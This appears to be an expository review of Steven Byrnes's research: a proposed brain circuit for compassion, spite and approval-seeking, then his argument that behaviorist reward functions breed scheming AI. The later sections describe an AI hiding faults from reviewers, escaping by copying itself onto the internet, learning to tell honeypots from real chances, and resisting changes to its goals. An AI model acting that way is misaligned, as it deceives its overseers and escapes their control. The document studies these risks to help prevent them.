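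In the November post, Byrnes is more specific about his uncertainty. He calls the background "rock-solid" in his own mind and says that his confidence falls as the argument goes on. The proposed instincts come near the end, and he describes them as speculative and "oversimplified at best". He could only guess at the brain region for several of the signals the circuit needs.

Under the procedure he set himself in 2022, Byrnes now had a theory and a rough match to the anatomy, but he had not reached the last step, in which experiments decide between rival theories. The high grade is fair for someone who had gone five years without a candidate answer, but nobody had tested the theory, so the grade reflects how well it fits what he already knew. In a later comment on the 2024 review, a reader described the programme as potentially very useful, but did not expect it to yield an explicit representation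 of human values that developers could hard-code into an AI. The reader also wanted the programme to engage more directly with the mathematical theory of agents.

Byrnes expected that he might eventually get stuck on a question the existing literature couldn't answer. He hoped that connectomics, the mapping of the brain's wiring, would help him get past this. Academic groups were slowly measuring the small cell groups of the hypothalamus and brainstem, and he wrote that "with a lot of luck" connectomics researchers might start mass-producing such measurements within the next few years. He encouraged readers to donate to the field or apply for jobs in it, including some for machine-learning engineers.

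The November post illustrates how wiring data could help. Byrnes thinks the brain has an innate signal for "thinking of another member of my species". He suggests looking for it by locating the brainstem's face detector, tracing its outputs, and studying each destination. A wiring map could make the tracing much faster, but researchers would still have to find out what each group of cells does. A map of a mouse brain would also be less useful for studying the wish for admiration, which Byrnes suspects rodents may not have.

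### The plans for 2025

Byrnes then put the neuroscience on hold. The reason he gave at the time was that he had been so deep in it that questions about AGI had piled up, and he now knew enough about social instincts to return to them. A year later, in the 2025 review, he added that he had sensed diminishing returns from puzzling over the brain. His plans for 2025 were:

- He would most likely start with the big picture. He wanted to work out what reward function, training environment and test protocols a brain-like AGI should have, and what people should hope its developers will do with it.
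- After that, he would probably return to neuroscience and to social instincts in particular, but only once he had thought hard about what AGI safety needed from them.
- Throughout the year, he would keep up with the wider field of AGI safety, including work on today's models, although these were not his main interest.
- He would continue teaching and outreach. This would probably include turning some of his blog posts into a peer-reviewed paper for a neuroscience journal in the spring. (The November post now also exists as a preprint, *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026).)

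He invited anyone who thought he should spend the year differently to get in touch and make their case.

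## The proposed circuit behind compassion, spite and the wish for approval

The circuit Byrnes proposed in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* centres on a few cell groups in the hypothalamus and brainstem. He has revised the post several times since November 2024. In April 2026 he renamed one of its main parts, and in May he rewrote the middle of the argument to fix "some errors and muddled thinking".

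### How the brainstem notices a person

Byrnes starts with a simpler reaction, the fear of spiders. He thinks the brainstem contains a crude detector, probably in the superior colliculus, that responds to certain patterns of blobs and movement. Centipedes also set it off, and an odd-looking spider that sits still may not. When the detector fires, it triggers innate reactions, including a jump in physiological arousal and an orienting reflex that turns the eyes and attention towards the spider.

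People also get nervous when someone tells them there is a spider behind them, even though no detector has fired. Byrnes explains this with "short-term predictors", small learning circuits mostly in the amygdala, the lateral septum and part of the nucleus accumbens. Like the predictor in his sketch of imprinting, each one learns from a training signal, which here shows whether the reaction happened. Cortical patterns that go with the reaction can then trigger it by themselves. The genes only have to specify which reaction serves as the training signal, not which neurons will stand for spiders.

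A reader objected that such learning would spread too widely, since most people wouldn't become afraid of exercise bikes after a spider once landed on one. Byrnes answered that they would, but too weakly to notice, and that a few uneventful encounters with other bikes would erase the effect. Five spiders on five different bikes, he said, would have a stronger effect.

He thinks a similar arrangement responds to other people. Detectors for faces, voices, gait and touch trigger what he now calls the social attention reflex, a quick, involuntary shift of attention to the other person. Predictors extend the reflex to people who are absent, so thinking about a friend in another city can trigger it too. He is confident that the detectors exist because practically all animals have innate behaviours, such as mating and parenting, that they direct at their own species. The Asterisk essay also describes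 the steering subsystem directing human attention to faces and voices. Byrnes is much less sure where the reflex is located. If he had to guess, he would pick one of the small cell groups in the medial preoptic part of the hypothalamus.

### How the brain reads another person's feelings

A face detector can signal that someone is there, but not how they feel. Byrnes's solution begins with one's own feelings.

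The cortex learns concepts for what happens in one's own body, just as it does for what one sees. One pattern of neurons comes to stand for pleasure and another for tension. These patterns have no labels, but the Steering Subsystem has its own direct signals for pleasure, pain and arousal. A predictor trained to predict one of those signals can find the learned concepts that go with it. Byrnes calls this an "interoceptive concept finder" (interoception is the sense of one's own body). He compares it to a linear probe, a simple tool that AI researchers fit to a neural network's internal activity to find where the network represents some property.

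The predictor has to learn at the right times. Someone reading a novel about a man in a rage is thinking about rage but feels mildly angry at most. If the predictor kept learning during the novel, its link between the concept of rage and real anger would weaken. Byrnes therefore proposes that the brain switches off the predictor's learning, though not its output, whenever people aren't attending to their own bodies.

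Now suppose that Zoe walks in, smiling:

1. The social attention reflex draws my attention to Zoe and, for a fraction of a second, away from my own body. My concepts of bodily feelings no longer have to match what my body is doing.
2. I know from my own life that smiling goes with pleasure, so the sight of her smile weakly activates my concept of pleasure.
3. The concept finder, which learned from my own pleasure, responds to the concept and sends a signal towards the Steering Subsystem.
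4. A gate lets the signal through only while the social attention reflex is active. The Steering Subsystem can therefore treat it as information about somebody else.

This is the transient empathetic simulation that Byrnes had suspected for years. The gate separates other people's feelings from one's own memories and plans, a job he had once given to spatial attention. Zoe's smile may bring me no pleasure of my own, but because learning is off, the brain doesn't treat the mismatch as an error and unlearn the response. Byrnes adds that "simulation" may be too strong a word, because a learned association between Zoe's smile and a feeling is enough, even if I don't take her perspective.

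The mechanism only works for feelings. If someone imagines Zoe looking at a saxophone, their Steering Subsystem can't use that, since it has no innate signal for saxophones. Byrnes concludes that social instincts can't respond directly to what another person sees or thinks, which he says matches everyday experience. Such a direct response is one of the clearer things his theory rules out.

In the comments on *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, a reader doubted that thinking "she's happy" has enough in common with being happy, and suggested that people might instead have innate detectors for facial expressions. Byrnes replied that the two thoughts only need to overlap, as "I am juggling" and "you are juggling" do. He also noted that blind people seem to have normal social intuitions. That is a good argument against a theory based only on faces, but it doesn't rule out innate detectors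 for tone of voice.

The same reader asked why people don't cheat by convincing themselves that their friends are happy. Byrnes said they sometimes try, but what they know limits what they can believe. He wouldn't explain why wishing to believe that Sally is happy doesn't have the same effect as believing it, because the answer involves details of brain algorithms that he doesn't want to discuss publicly. His caution is consistent with his worries about speeding up AGI, but it means other people can't check this step.

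### The size and sign of the reward

The Steering Subsystem now has a signal for whether another person seems to feel good or bad. In Byrnes's proposal, turning that signal into a reward requires two more signals.

One parameter in Byrnes's proposed circuit is "friend (+) vs enemy (–)". When it is positive, the other person feels like a teammate. Their pleasure is then rewarding and their displeasure unpleasant, which produces compassion. When it is negative, the signs flip, which produces spite and schadenfreude. At the negative extreme, it prompts an immediate physical attack. Byrnes expects to find two groups of neurons that inhibit each other, as in hunger, where one hypothalamic group is active when an animal is hungry and a nearby group is active when it is full. He leaves open most of what moves the parameter, but one likely influence is whether good things happen around the other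 person, such as when they give food to someone who is hungry.

The other signal is arousal, which tracks how much seems to be at stake. In Byrnes's example, a neighbour and a boss both count as friends, but the boss's moods provoke a stronger reaction. He means a jump in arousal within a fraction of a second of noticing and recognising someone. He attributes it to the locus coeruleus, a group of about 30,000 neurons in the brainstem whose activity can rise and fall within half a second.

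Byrnes draws the circuit as boxes and arrows. In simplified pseudocode, it looks like this:

```
when the social attention reflex fires:
    turn attention to the other person and away from my own body
    feeling = output of the concept finder   (+ pleasure, - displeasure)
    stakes  = my own jump in arousal         (0 or more)
    side    = friend-or-enemy setting        (+ friend, - enemy)
    reward  = side × stakes × feeling

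otherwise:
    no reward from this circuit
    if I am attending to my own body, keep training the concept finder
```

He gives no formula, and multiplying the three numbers is just the simplest way to write down what he describes. Suppose that a friend, a stranger and a rival each stub a toe in front of me, and that all three seem to feel equally bad. The numbers here are purely illustrative:

| Person | Side | Stakes | Feeling | Reward |
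|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friend | +1 | 0.6 | −5 | −3 |
| Stranger | +0.1 | 0.2 | −5 | −0.1 |
| Rival | −0.5 | 0.8 | −5 | +2 |

I feel bad for the friend and want to help, hardly react to the stranger, and rather enjoy the rival's pain. If the stranger screamed, my arousal would jump and my sympathy would grow with it. These rewards train the critic like any others, so over time I come to want my friends to be well even when I can't see them.

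### Why the same circuit makes people want approval

Suppose my friend stubbed a toe on a bag I had left in the doorway and now looks up at me in annoyance. The calculation is still that a friend feels bad, so I feel bad, but this time my friend's displeasure is about me. Byrnes had expected the wish to be liked to require an extra mechanism that could signal to the Steering Subsystem whom a feeling was about. He came to think it doesn't, because the circuit is most active at moments like this one.

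When Zoe says hello, talks to me or stares at me from across the room, my social attention reflex may fire once a second or more, and Zoe is probably thinking about me. Learning attaches value to whatever I had in mind just before the reward arrived. In these situations, I was usually thinking about how Zoe felt about me. So I learn to want Zoe to think well of me, as well as to be happy.

In Byrnes's experience, compassion and the wish for approval vary somewhat independently, even though he proposes that the same circuit underlies both. He attributes this to differences in when the circuit fires. Someone who barely reacts to people in the background, but strongly to eye contact, would get most of the circuit's reward while others were paying attention to them, and so would develop a strong wish for approval and less compassion. He suggests the reverse for many autistic people, who may react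 readily to people in the background but find eye contact so overwhelming that they avoid it. In a footnote, he predicts that extraverts and thrill-seekers will tend to have more status drive relative to compassion, though he hadn't checked this and doesn't consider it a strong prediction.

The circuit also changes Byrnes's account of whose approval people want. In his earlier formula, the factor k grew with how much a person likes Tom. It now grows with how much seems to be at stake with Tom, so the approval of a boss the person only mildly likes can matter a lot. Byrnes's nine-year-old son, for example, constantly tries to impress his parents but "couldn't care less" about the admiration of a four-year-old who idolised him.

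The wish to be feared needs a separate circuit, which Byrnes thinks could work in parallel. It would reward signs of fear or submission in other people instead of signs of pleasure. He noticed that it might work wrongly when a bully threatens two friends and one of them submits, because the other friend would find the submission rewarding. He would fix this by blocking the circuit in anyone who is afraid.

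### Four kinds of reward

A year later, Byrnes worked out what the compassion and spite circuit would do in everyday life. In *Social drives 1* (2025), he sorts its rewards by whether the other person feels like a friend or an enemy and whether that person is thinking about me:

| | The other person is not thinking about me | The other person is thinking about me |
|---|---|---|
| **Friend** | **Sympathy Reward:** I want them to feel good. It leads to helping, but also to looking away from suffering and to dehumanization. | **Approval Reward:** I want them to feel good about me. It leads to credit-seeking, pride, norm-following and the pursuit of prestige. |
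| **Enemy** | **Schadenfreude Reward:** I want them to suffer. It leads to spite and to pleasure in their misfortune. | **Provocation Reward:** I want to get a rise out of them. It leads to picking fights. |

He has written little about the two enemy rewards, which he considers less important for AI.

Sympathy Reward makes it a relief to end a friend's suffering, but people can get the same relief by no longer registering it. Byrnes says they can think about something else, or focus on the sufferer's deformities instead of their face, so that they don't really see them as a person. They can also come to see the sufferer as an enemy or as unimportant, or persuade themselves that the sufferer is doing fine. He thinks motivated reasoning pushes people towards all of these, and that this helps explain dehumanization, such as indifference to the suffering of slaves. He then has to explain why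 anyone ever pays attention to a suffering friend. He attributes this partly to anxiety, which draws attention back to unpleasant things, and partly to Approval Reward, which makes it pleasant to imagine being seen as compassionate.

Sympathy can also extend too far, as when people worry about the welfare of teddy bears. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes says that the innate detectors reliably lead people to care about family members but not bacteria. Individuals and cultures differ on cases in between, such as flies. Someone who regards bees as automatons may start to care about them after reading a blog post, or because their friends do.

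Some outside work supports a link between hostility and lost sympathy. In *Emotions as constituents, predictors and outcomes of dehumanization*, Giner-Sorolla, Martínez and colleagues write that hostile emotions can promote the dehumanization of other groups. But this fits Byrnes's circuit only loosely. An enemy's pain can please me only if I still register the enemy as someone with feelings. If I stopped, I would feel nothing, and the circuit gives no obvious reason why hatred should lead to that.

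### Pride, norms and status

Byrnes thinks Approval Reward has far more complicated effects, which he describes in *Social drives 2* (2025). It makes credit feel good and blame feel bad. At best this becomes a desire to help, but at worst it leads people to flatter and lie, and bureaucrats to pretend not to see a problem. It makes people want others to be glad to see them, so they seek prestige. It also makes them follow norms, but mainly those of people who matter to them, so thirteen-year-olds copy seventeen-year-olds and ignore forty-year-olds.

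Punishing people who break norms is harder to explain. A reader pointed out that shaming a liar earns approval only if people already take it as a sign that one values honesty, so approval could keep such a custom going but couldn't start it. Byrnes answered in two stages. First, people get angry at whoever makes their lives worse, as when Alice gets annoyed with her sister Beth for lobbying for sushi when Alice wants pizza. Everyone learns from such scenes that anger reveals what a person cares about. Second, Carol can use this to impress Doris by getting angry at Ella for breaking a norm Doris cares about. The reader found this plausible, but the explanation depends on conflicts moving people towards "enemy", through a mechanism that Byrnes hasn't worked out in detail.

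Since predictors can trigger the circuit when nobody else is there, imagining a friend's approval brings a faint reward, which Byrnes identifies with pride. He wouldn't be surprised if some people turned their attention to how they look to others 10,000 times a day, often without noticing. When someone important to him compliments one of his blog posts, he feels a strong urge to re-read it. He eventually realised that he was imagining that person reading and liking each paragraph. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions* (2025), he uses pride to explain how people stick to long plans. For example, someone who gives up money now to save for a car can feel proud of saving long before they buy it.

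Approval also shapes self-image. Suppose I like both reading in bed and walking alone. If my friends admire solitary walks and look down on reading, I will think of walking as what I really want and reading as an addiction. If my friends were bookish, I would think the reverse. Byrnes's explanation is that thinking about myself partly involves picturing how I look to others, so I see my own wishes with the approval or disapproval I imagine from them.

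He extends the theory to sociopathy, which he suspects comes from low physiological arousal. Because arousal multiplies all four rewards, low arousal would weaken them but leave hunger at its normal strength.

### The evidence so far

The closest experimental evidence that Byrnes cites for the circuit itself comes from rats. In a 2015 study by Márquez and colleagues, rats helped other rats by choosing which arm of a T-shaped maze to enter. In a 2014 study by Bartal and colleagues, rats released others from restraints only if they felt friendly towards them. A friend-or-enemy setting would produce that pattern. Byrnes grants that neither result requires his circuit, since rats might squeak in a certain way when happy and other rats might find the squeak rewarding. He also couldn't find evidence on whether rats make flexible plans to hurt rats they hate, rather than just attacking them on the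 spot, so rodents may have only the compassionate half of the circuit.

Research shows that the hypothalamus contains the general kind of parts that Byrnes's proposed circuit needs. Tan-Yang Autism Center's *Hypothalamic Circuit Control of Instinctive Social Need* (2023) describes work from Catherine Dulac's laboratory, which found hypothalamic neurons active during two opposite social states, isolation and the rebound that follows it. These look like the opposing groups that Byrnes expects for friend and enemy, but they concern the need for company, and he thinks loneliness has its own circuit.

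Other findings suggest that experience can change how an animal responds to particular individuals. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, reports two studies of newly found hypothalamic circuits that help submissive mice learn to avoid aggressors and aggressive mice learn to curb their attacks. In an interview with the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre, Cornelius Gross describes animals that avoid others more after being bullied. A learned friend-or-enemy setting could explain some of this. But avoiding a bully isn't evidence for the spite circuit, because it doesn't show that the animal wants the bully to suffer.

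One result fits less well with Byrnes's division of the brain. UCLA's *Nature or nurture* (2017) describes research at Caltech on the ventromedial hypothalamus, a region involved in innate social behaviour. The researchers found that the region changes with experience, although neuroscientists had widely presumed that such circuits were hardwired. One of the researchers, Ann Kennedy, said they used to think of it as "more like a plumbing system than a computer". Byrnes could answer that learned predictors elsewhere send signals to the hypothalamus, so its activity would change even if its own wiring stayed the same. To test that answer, researchers would have to find out where the learning happens. If it happens in the hypothalamus, his circuit could still exist, but researchers couldn't determine its innate rules just by examining an adult brain.

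Neuroscientists have shown more interest in the wider framework than in this particular circuit. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Adam Marblestone* (2025), Marblestone discusses Byrnes's two subsystems and suggests that evolution may have built a lot of complexity into the brain's loss functions, which are roughly its training signals. That is consistent with the circuit Byrnes proposes, but also with many others. Byrnes finds it elegant that one circuit might explain so much, but he says there could equally well have been two, three or seven.

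The rest of his case comes from everyday life, and readers have tested it with examples that seem hard to explain. People can admire a rival. Byrnes thinks they switch between "friend" and "enemy" within a second or two, depending on which side of the rival they have in mind. People also feel guilty about things that nobody will discover. He compares this to sitting on a sealed box with a giant spider inside, which is unnerving even to someone who knows the spider can't get out. Another reader reported feeling almost no guilt or concern for others but being extremely sensitive to their opinions, which seems odd if one circuit produces both. Byrnes speculated that the reader might feel concern and guilt without noticing them, and the reader thought that was only part of the explanation.

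Each of these answers is reasonable, but the reader who raised the first two cases told Byrnes that he seemed to be adding mechanisms to the model as he went. Byrnes replied that he was "acutely aware of the risk of post-hoc storytelling" and that much of what he had said was low-confidence brainstorming.

In *Excerpts from my neuroscience to-do list* (2025), he also lists gaps of his own. He says he still needs a circuit for anger that would explain why finding someone to blame is so satisfying and why angry people want the other person to know about it. He would also like to explain why people vent, and to reconcile his ideas with the huge literature on personality. In notes added in September 2026, he reports good progress on anger and related behaviours, which he hadn't yet written up, and not much on personality.

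### What could refute it

After *Social drives 1*, the reader who had complained about the gears proposed several experiments. One would test Byrnes's claim that people can't feel admiration and schadenfreude towards the same person at the same instant. Volunteers would see rapid prompts about a rival's admirable and blameworthy sides while electrodes recorded activity in their cheek and brow muscles. If the claim is right, the two sets of muscles should activate alternately. Byrnes objected that nobody knows how facial muscles correspond to the signals he has in mind, and that two expressions in quick succession might look simultaneous.

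Another proposal was to test whether stage fright increases with the number of faces watching. Byrnes said he could explain either the presence or the absence of a correlation between stage fright and looking at the audience's eyes. If there was one, eye contact might cause the fear, and if there wasn't, frightened people might be avoiding eye contact. He doubted that almost any psychology experiment on these questions would be worth the time. He argued that an experiment can favour one hypothesis over another, but he almost never has two, because finding even one that fits what he already knows takes all his effort.

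This is a problem for the theory as well as the experiments, because Byrnes relies heavily on everyday anecdotes, which leave even more room for interpretation than controlled studies do.

A drug that dampens arousal might give a clearer result, because Byrnes has suggested two different effects of arousal. In the 2024 post, he raises the possibility that it makes all good things seem better and all bad things worse. In his theory of sociopathy, he assumes that it doesn't affect most other drives, such as hunger. If the drug weakened people's sympathy and their wish for approval but not their enjoyment of food, that would support the second view. If it had no effect on sympathy or the wish for approval, that would be evidence against his account of what sets the size of the reward.

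Experiments on neurons could test the circuit more directly. If researchers silenced the cells behind the social attention reflex in rats, the rats should stop caring about a trapped companion but still respond normally to food and to their own pain. If they kept helping as before, the proposed circuit could not be what makes rats help. Stimulating the "enemy" cells should make a rat work to keep a former friend in distress. Even a clear failure in rats would not rule out a different circuit in humans. Researchers would first have to find the cells, and Byrnes says that, to his knowledge, the friend and enemy groups are "not yet known to science".

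## The 2025 review: from neuroscience to the design of reward functions

Byrnes spent 2025 on the work he had put off while he studied the brain. He had a hypothesis about human social instincts and wanted to apply it to the alignment problem, which is how to get an AGI to want what its developers intend. He published his review of the year, the 2025 edition of *My AGI safety research*, on 11 December.

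The work went slowly in 2025. Byrnes compares it to wading through waist-deep mud, and his 2024 research to zipping down a street. By December, he says, he was still in the mud, but "in a noticeably different part" of it. To keep his spirits up, he kept a private list of things he thought he had learned since 2024, and it got pretty long.

In a footnote, Byrnes gives three reasons why he finds neuroscience easier than alignment. Neuroscientists have collected a great deal of experimental evidence, whereas nobody can run experiments on a brain-like AGI. Questions about the brain also certainly have answers, while the alignment problem may not have a solution. Finally, his confusions about the brain are small and isolated, surrounded by things he thinks he understands, which he can't yet say of his confusions about alignment.

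The first reason is a little generous to neuroscience, since nobody has made most of the measurements his theory needs. But he could at least check his ideas about social instincts against everyday life, while in alignment he has mainly arguments and other people's objections to them. He credits a colleague, Seth Herd, with catching a mistake in a draft of his posts on social drives, which prompted a complete rewrite. He also says a reader's patient, sceptical questions in comment threads led directly to two other posts.

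Byrnes is proudest of his progress on how a reward function could produce an agent that isn't a ruthless optimizer that treats people and norms only as tools or obstacles.

### Lying and getting caught lying

*We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025), which Byrnes based on a five-minute talk, begins with an example of how much can depend on a few lines of code. AlphaZero, a program that teaches itself board games, gets better at winning because it receives +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. If someone swapped the signs, it would get better at losing, which in Reversi amounts to mastering a different game. Byrnes thinks a powerful AGI with the wrong reward function would be indifferent to whether people live or die.

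He then notes that a penalty for lying, which seems like a good idea, is in practice the same as a penalty for getting caught lying, which seems like a bad one. This is because the reward function can respond only to lies that someone or something detects.

Byrnes had long been confused about whether this would make a brain-like AGI scheme. He worked through the question in February 2025 in *Self-dialogue*, and in July he published a version one-fifth as long, *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming*. He calls a reward function "behaviorist" if it depends only on an AI's visible behaviour or on the state of the world. Examples include points for winning a game and the models that score a chatbot's answers after training on examples of good and bad ones. He says that almost every reward function in the literature is behaviorist, and that all behaviorist ones will eventually produce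 AIs that scheme, meaning that they pretend to be docile while looking for a chance to escape control or seize power. An AI that always behaves well because it never finds a chance still counts as scheming.

Byrnes gives no figures, so the ones in this example are invented. Suppose an AI does 100 programming jobs, each with a fault that it can report or hide. It gets no points for reporting a fault. If it hides one, it gains 1 point if the reviewers miss the fault and loses 10 if they find it. The reviewers miss 5 out of 100 hidden faults.

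| What the AI does | Total reward |
|---|---|
| Reports every fault | 0 |
| Hides every fault | 5 × 1 − 95 × 10 = −945 |
| Hides only the faults that reviewers will miss | 5 × 1 = +5 |

As the AI gets better at predicting what reviewers will miss, training favours the last row. A harsher penalty would change only the middle row. Better reviewers might miss one fault instead of five, but Byrnes thinks nobody can catch every violation, including the subtle borderline cases.

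Byrnes considers how an AI that hides a fault might go on to try to take over the world. He expects the AI to develop a general liking for breaking rules when it can get away with it. He also argues that almost any goal would give it a reason to smuggle a copy of itself onto the internet, where the copy could gather money and power as a "friend on the outside". If the AI's goal were to win video games, the copy could buy computing power for its experiments. If its goal were to write a great scientific paper, the copy could hire ghostwriters. Byrnes grants that this only shows escape to be an effective strategy, and that training doesn't find every effective strategy. He spends most of the post on reasons training might not find this one.

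One is that developers could set traps, called honeypots, in which the AI seems to have a chance to escape, and punish it for taking the bait. Byrnes recommends honeypots as a check but doesn't expect them to change what the AI wants. The AI would learn to tell traps from real opportunities, much as someone who buys a lousy scone learns that this scone was lousy and goes on liking good ones. Guards may catch and punish a prisoner for several escape attempts, but if a riot later leaves the front door open and a bus is waiting outside, he will get on it. The prisoner comparison assumes that the AI already wants something that freedom would help it get, but that is a modest assumption about an AI that people built to carry out ambitious projects.

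Byrnes also argues against the hope that training will settle on "follow the rules" because it is simpler than "follow the rules unless nobody will notice". He answers that game-playing programs can already learn that the ghosts in Pac-Man are bad to touch except when they turn blue, so an AGI could surely learn an exception for when it won't get caught.

Developers train today's chatbots with human feedback, yet the chatbots show no wish to launch coups. Byrnes explained in 2025 that LLMs got most of their abilities from predicting text, and that training with feedback made them more polite and slightly less capable. He was more worried about newer training that rewards answers a computer can verify. Models trained this way had already lied and cheated, and he thought that much more of this training might lead to scheming.

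One reader noted that developers reward an AI for what it does within a limited period, so training would encourage a plan to seize power only if it paid off within that period. Byrnes replied that the length of past training does not limit how far ahead a brain-like AGI can plan. He pointed out that people pursue plans that take decades, and that his ten-year-old son has a thirty-year career plan.

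The other objection concerned AI assistants that would help people supervise the AI in training. A reader argued that these assistants don't have to be perfect, only good enough that the AI can't systematically exploit them. The reader accused Byrnes of assuming that hostile AIs have perfect abilities while helpful ones are always flawed, and told him to "pick an assumption and stick with it!" Byrnes rewrote the passage and granted that assistants might keep a comparably powerful AI from drifting too far towards scheming. But he said he was only claiming that the AI would love to escape if it were sure of getting away with it. Similarly, a small boy who gets a thrill from climbing a play structure may say he wants to go to outer space. It's trivial to keep him on the ground, but to keep him from wanting to go, someone would have to follow him around and stop him from ever climbing anything.

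This narrower claim is easier to defend. It seems right that training on behaviour rewards undetected cheating. The argument that small undetected cheating would grow into a desire for world domination depends much more on comparisons with children and prisoners. Nobody can check whether a brain-like AGI's desires would spread in the same way until someone builds one.

### Rewards that respond to thoughts

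Byrnes has to explain why people don't all turn out like this, since they also learn from reward and get away with things. He answers that some human rewards depend on what a person is thinking.

In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), Byrnes imagines an all-powerful being, Omega, who visits every day with a button. On the first day, pressing it would put a speck of dust in the eye of an alien impossibly far away and prevent 100,000 people from ever contracting HIV. Byrnes would press it. The deals get worse, and by the tenth day the button would vaporize a planet of billions of happy aliens in exchange for a small bubble tea for his spouse. He would refuse, even though nobody would ever find out. An AI with a behaviorist reward that went through a similar series of small and then larger violations would learn to like them, because it would never be penalized. Byrnes does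 get a penalty, because thinking of the aliens suffering makes him feel bad as immediately as stubbing his toe would.

One reader suspected that at least 1 to 5 percent of people would keep pressing, and that fear of the police explains more of human decency than Byrnes allows. Byrnes agreed. He uses human kindness to show that such motives are possible and makes no claim about how common they are.

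He attributes the reaction to the aliens to the circuit he proposed in 2024. People learn what suffering looks like from others who are physically present. When nobody is there, the predictor that recognizes other people stops learning but keeps working, so the thought of a distant victim can trigger it, and the victim's absence doesn't teach it to stop responding. In *Reward Function Design* (2025), a glossary of the ideas he found most useful that year, he uses the fear of spiders to show why this matters. If the brain issued a penalty only for a spider in plain view, a person could feel better just by closing their eyes. Learned predictors prevent this by triggering the penalty even when the spider is out of sight. Byrnes calls this generalization "upstream" of the reward because it changes which situations produce reward. Most AI systems generalize only downstream, in what they learn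 from rewards they have already received.

His other example is pride. People who feel proud of what they are doing get the reward now, for their present conduct and thoughts, so pride doesn't directly push them to scheme for a future result. Wanting to impress a friend tomorrow, by contrast, gives them a reason to make plans and perhaps to deceive.

Some researchers expect powerful AIs to be ruthless by default, and others answer that humans and LLMs plainly aren't. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions*, Byrnes argues that this long-running dispute is about whether future AIs will have something like Approval Reward, the drive to have others think well of us.

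His clearest example is how agents regard changes in their own goals. If an AI wants to cure cancer, it has a reason to keep that goal until it succeeds, so it will resist attempts to change it. But people often welcome changes in their values and call them growth. Byrnes argues that this is because the human reward function responds to our desires as well as our actions, so we come to want to have the desires our friends and idols would admire. If they admire people who change with age, we are happy to change.

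Byrnes also applies the idea to institutions. He estimates that about 99 percent of people are intrinsically motivated to follow norms and to punish those who break them, which gives the honest majority of judges, police officers and tax officials a chance against the rest. Agents without that motive would need rules that hold up even if the enforcers conspire to break them. He says no society has ever had such rules.

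He thinks LLMs show some of this motivation because they imitate people. An AGI that learns mainly from reward would have none unless programmers deliberately put it in, and nobody knows how to do that. One reader replied that building sophisticated AIs that aren't scary maximizers seems very feasible, since developers are already doing so. Byrnes answered that they probably disagreed mostly about whether AI will continue to be based on LLMs. He said that AlphaZero does act like a maximizer, and that nobody knows any other way to build an AI that is superhuman at Go. Another reader complained that if approval can explain even saving up for a car, it can explain almost anything, and asked what the theory predicts that its rivals don't. This complaint is reasonable and resembles the earlier worry that Byrnes adds mechanisms as he goes.

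A reader of the post on scheming raised the most serious objection to rewards for thoughts, asking whether the same argument applied to them. If the reward depends on some internal sign of sincerity, an AI could learn to produce the sign without being sincere, just as it learned to fool inspectors. The reader still considered such rewards an improvement. Byrnes partly agreed with the objection. He thinks curiosity, a reward for encountering something new, makes alignment harder even though it is also non-behaviorist. He considers rewards that respond to thoughts necessary if developers use reinforcement learning at all, but not sufficient.

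Byrnes's own account of sympathy contains an example of the problem. People who find a friend's suffering unpleasant sometimes learn not to notice it, which ends the penalty without helping the friend. An AGI that understood its own workings might find more thorough ways to do the same. Byrnes has a plausible reason why the argument about scheming doesn't fully apply to humans, but he hasn't yet identified an AGI reward function to which it wouldn't apply.

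### The call for a new field

Since he had no such reward function, Byrnes ended the year by asking others to help look for one. He says a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning will probably spend a few paragraphs on what the reward function should be and the rest on how to maximize it. He knows of a few prominent researchers who have made proposals, including the reinforcement learning pioneers Richard Sutton and David Silver, and Yann LeCun. He calls their proposals "fundamentally doomed" but gives the researchers credit for making them. He wants neuroscientists to collect data, especially wiring maps, that would identify the circuits behind compassion and norm-following, and he wants AI researchers to think more broadly about what a reward function can be.

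The comments on *We need a field of Reward Function Design* were mostly about a comparison Byrnes had used to argue that brain-like learning is worth taking seriously. He wrote that a person learns to drive with minimal instruction and about a week of practice, whereas teaching an AI to drive took dozens of experts, 15 years and $5 billion. Readers pointed out that learners already have years of experience of the world, and that people have spent over a century redesigning cars, roads and signs to suit human drivers. These objections weaken the comparison but don't affect his point that few people study reward functions. Another reader argued that the field would be just as useful for LLMs, because developers increasingly train them with reinforcement learning and rarely test the effects of different reward functions.

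Among the readers who offered solutions, one recommended research on goals that would let people shut an AI down, an approach that requires the AI to maximize its reward faithfully. In his reply under *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes distinguished designing a reward function from designing a motivation. He asked why someone who could write the right motivation perfectly in code would need a reward function at all, since they could delete the reinforcement learning and put the motivation straight into the part of the AI that makes plans. If they used it as a reward instead, they would still face the tricky problem of getting the AI to learn the intended goal from it.

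Another reader suggested treating reward as evidence about what is valuable, so that an AI unsure of the evidence would hesitate before doing anything irreversible. A later commenter on *Reward Function Design* proposed adding a formula for risk aversion on top of the AI's existing reward, and claimed that this makes it trivial to prevent the AI from exploiting loopholes. Such caution might well stop an AI from gambling, but someone still has to choose the reward that the formula is added to.

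### Whether to keep correcting an AI's desires

Byrnes's other main result of the year is a dilemma about when developers should switch off or limit a brain-like AGI's learning of new desires. He describes such an AGI as running two learning algorithms. One learns facts, as when someone hears that Kampala is the capital of Uganda, which doesn't change what they want. The other learns desires, as when someone tries a new activity, enjoys it and wants to do it again. Developers could switch off or limit the second, but not the first, because an AGI that stopped learning about the world would be of little use.

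If they leave it on, the AGI's desires match the reward function more and more closely, mistakes included, which Byrnes calls over-sculpting. For example, if praise from humans is part of the reward, the AGI could get more of it by kidnapping people's families and demanding praise. Developers may block one route, but the learning algorithm will tend to find another, which Byrnes compares to a river finding its way to the sea.

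If they switch it off, which he calls under-sculpting, the AGI keeps the desires it has at that moment. These may depend on accidents of its training, such as what it encountered first. Byrnes considers that a minor problem. The major one is that the desires can lose their meaning as the AGI learns.

Under Plan Type 1, for example, developers plant a desire of their choice in the AGI. In the version Byrnes sketched in 2023, they look inside the AGI for a concept such as "human flourishing", make it extremely desirable to the AGI, and prevent later learning from weakening that desire or creating a rival to it. But a concept is a loose bundle of associations, which change as the AGI discovers new things. Sooner or later the AGI will consider an action that fits some of those associations very well and others badly. Byrnes gives the everyday example of an AGI that wants to be deferential and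 helpful, and considers talking an unhappy religious fundamentalist out of their faith. Future technology could produce much stranger cases.

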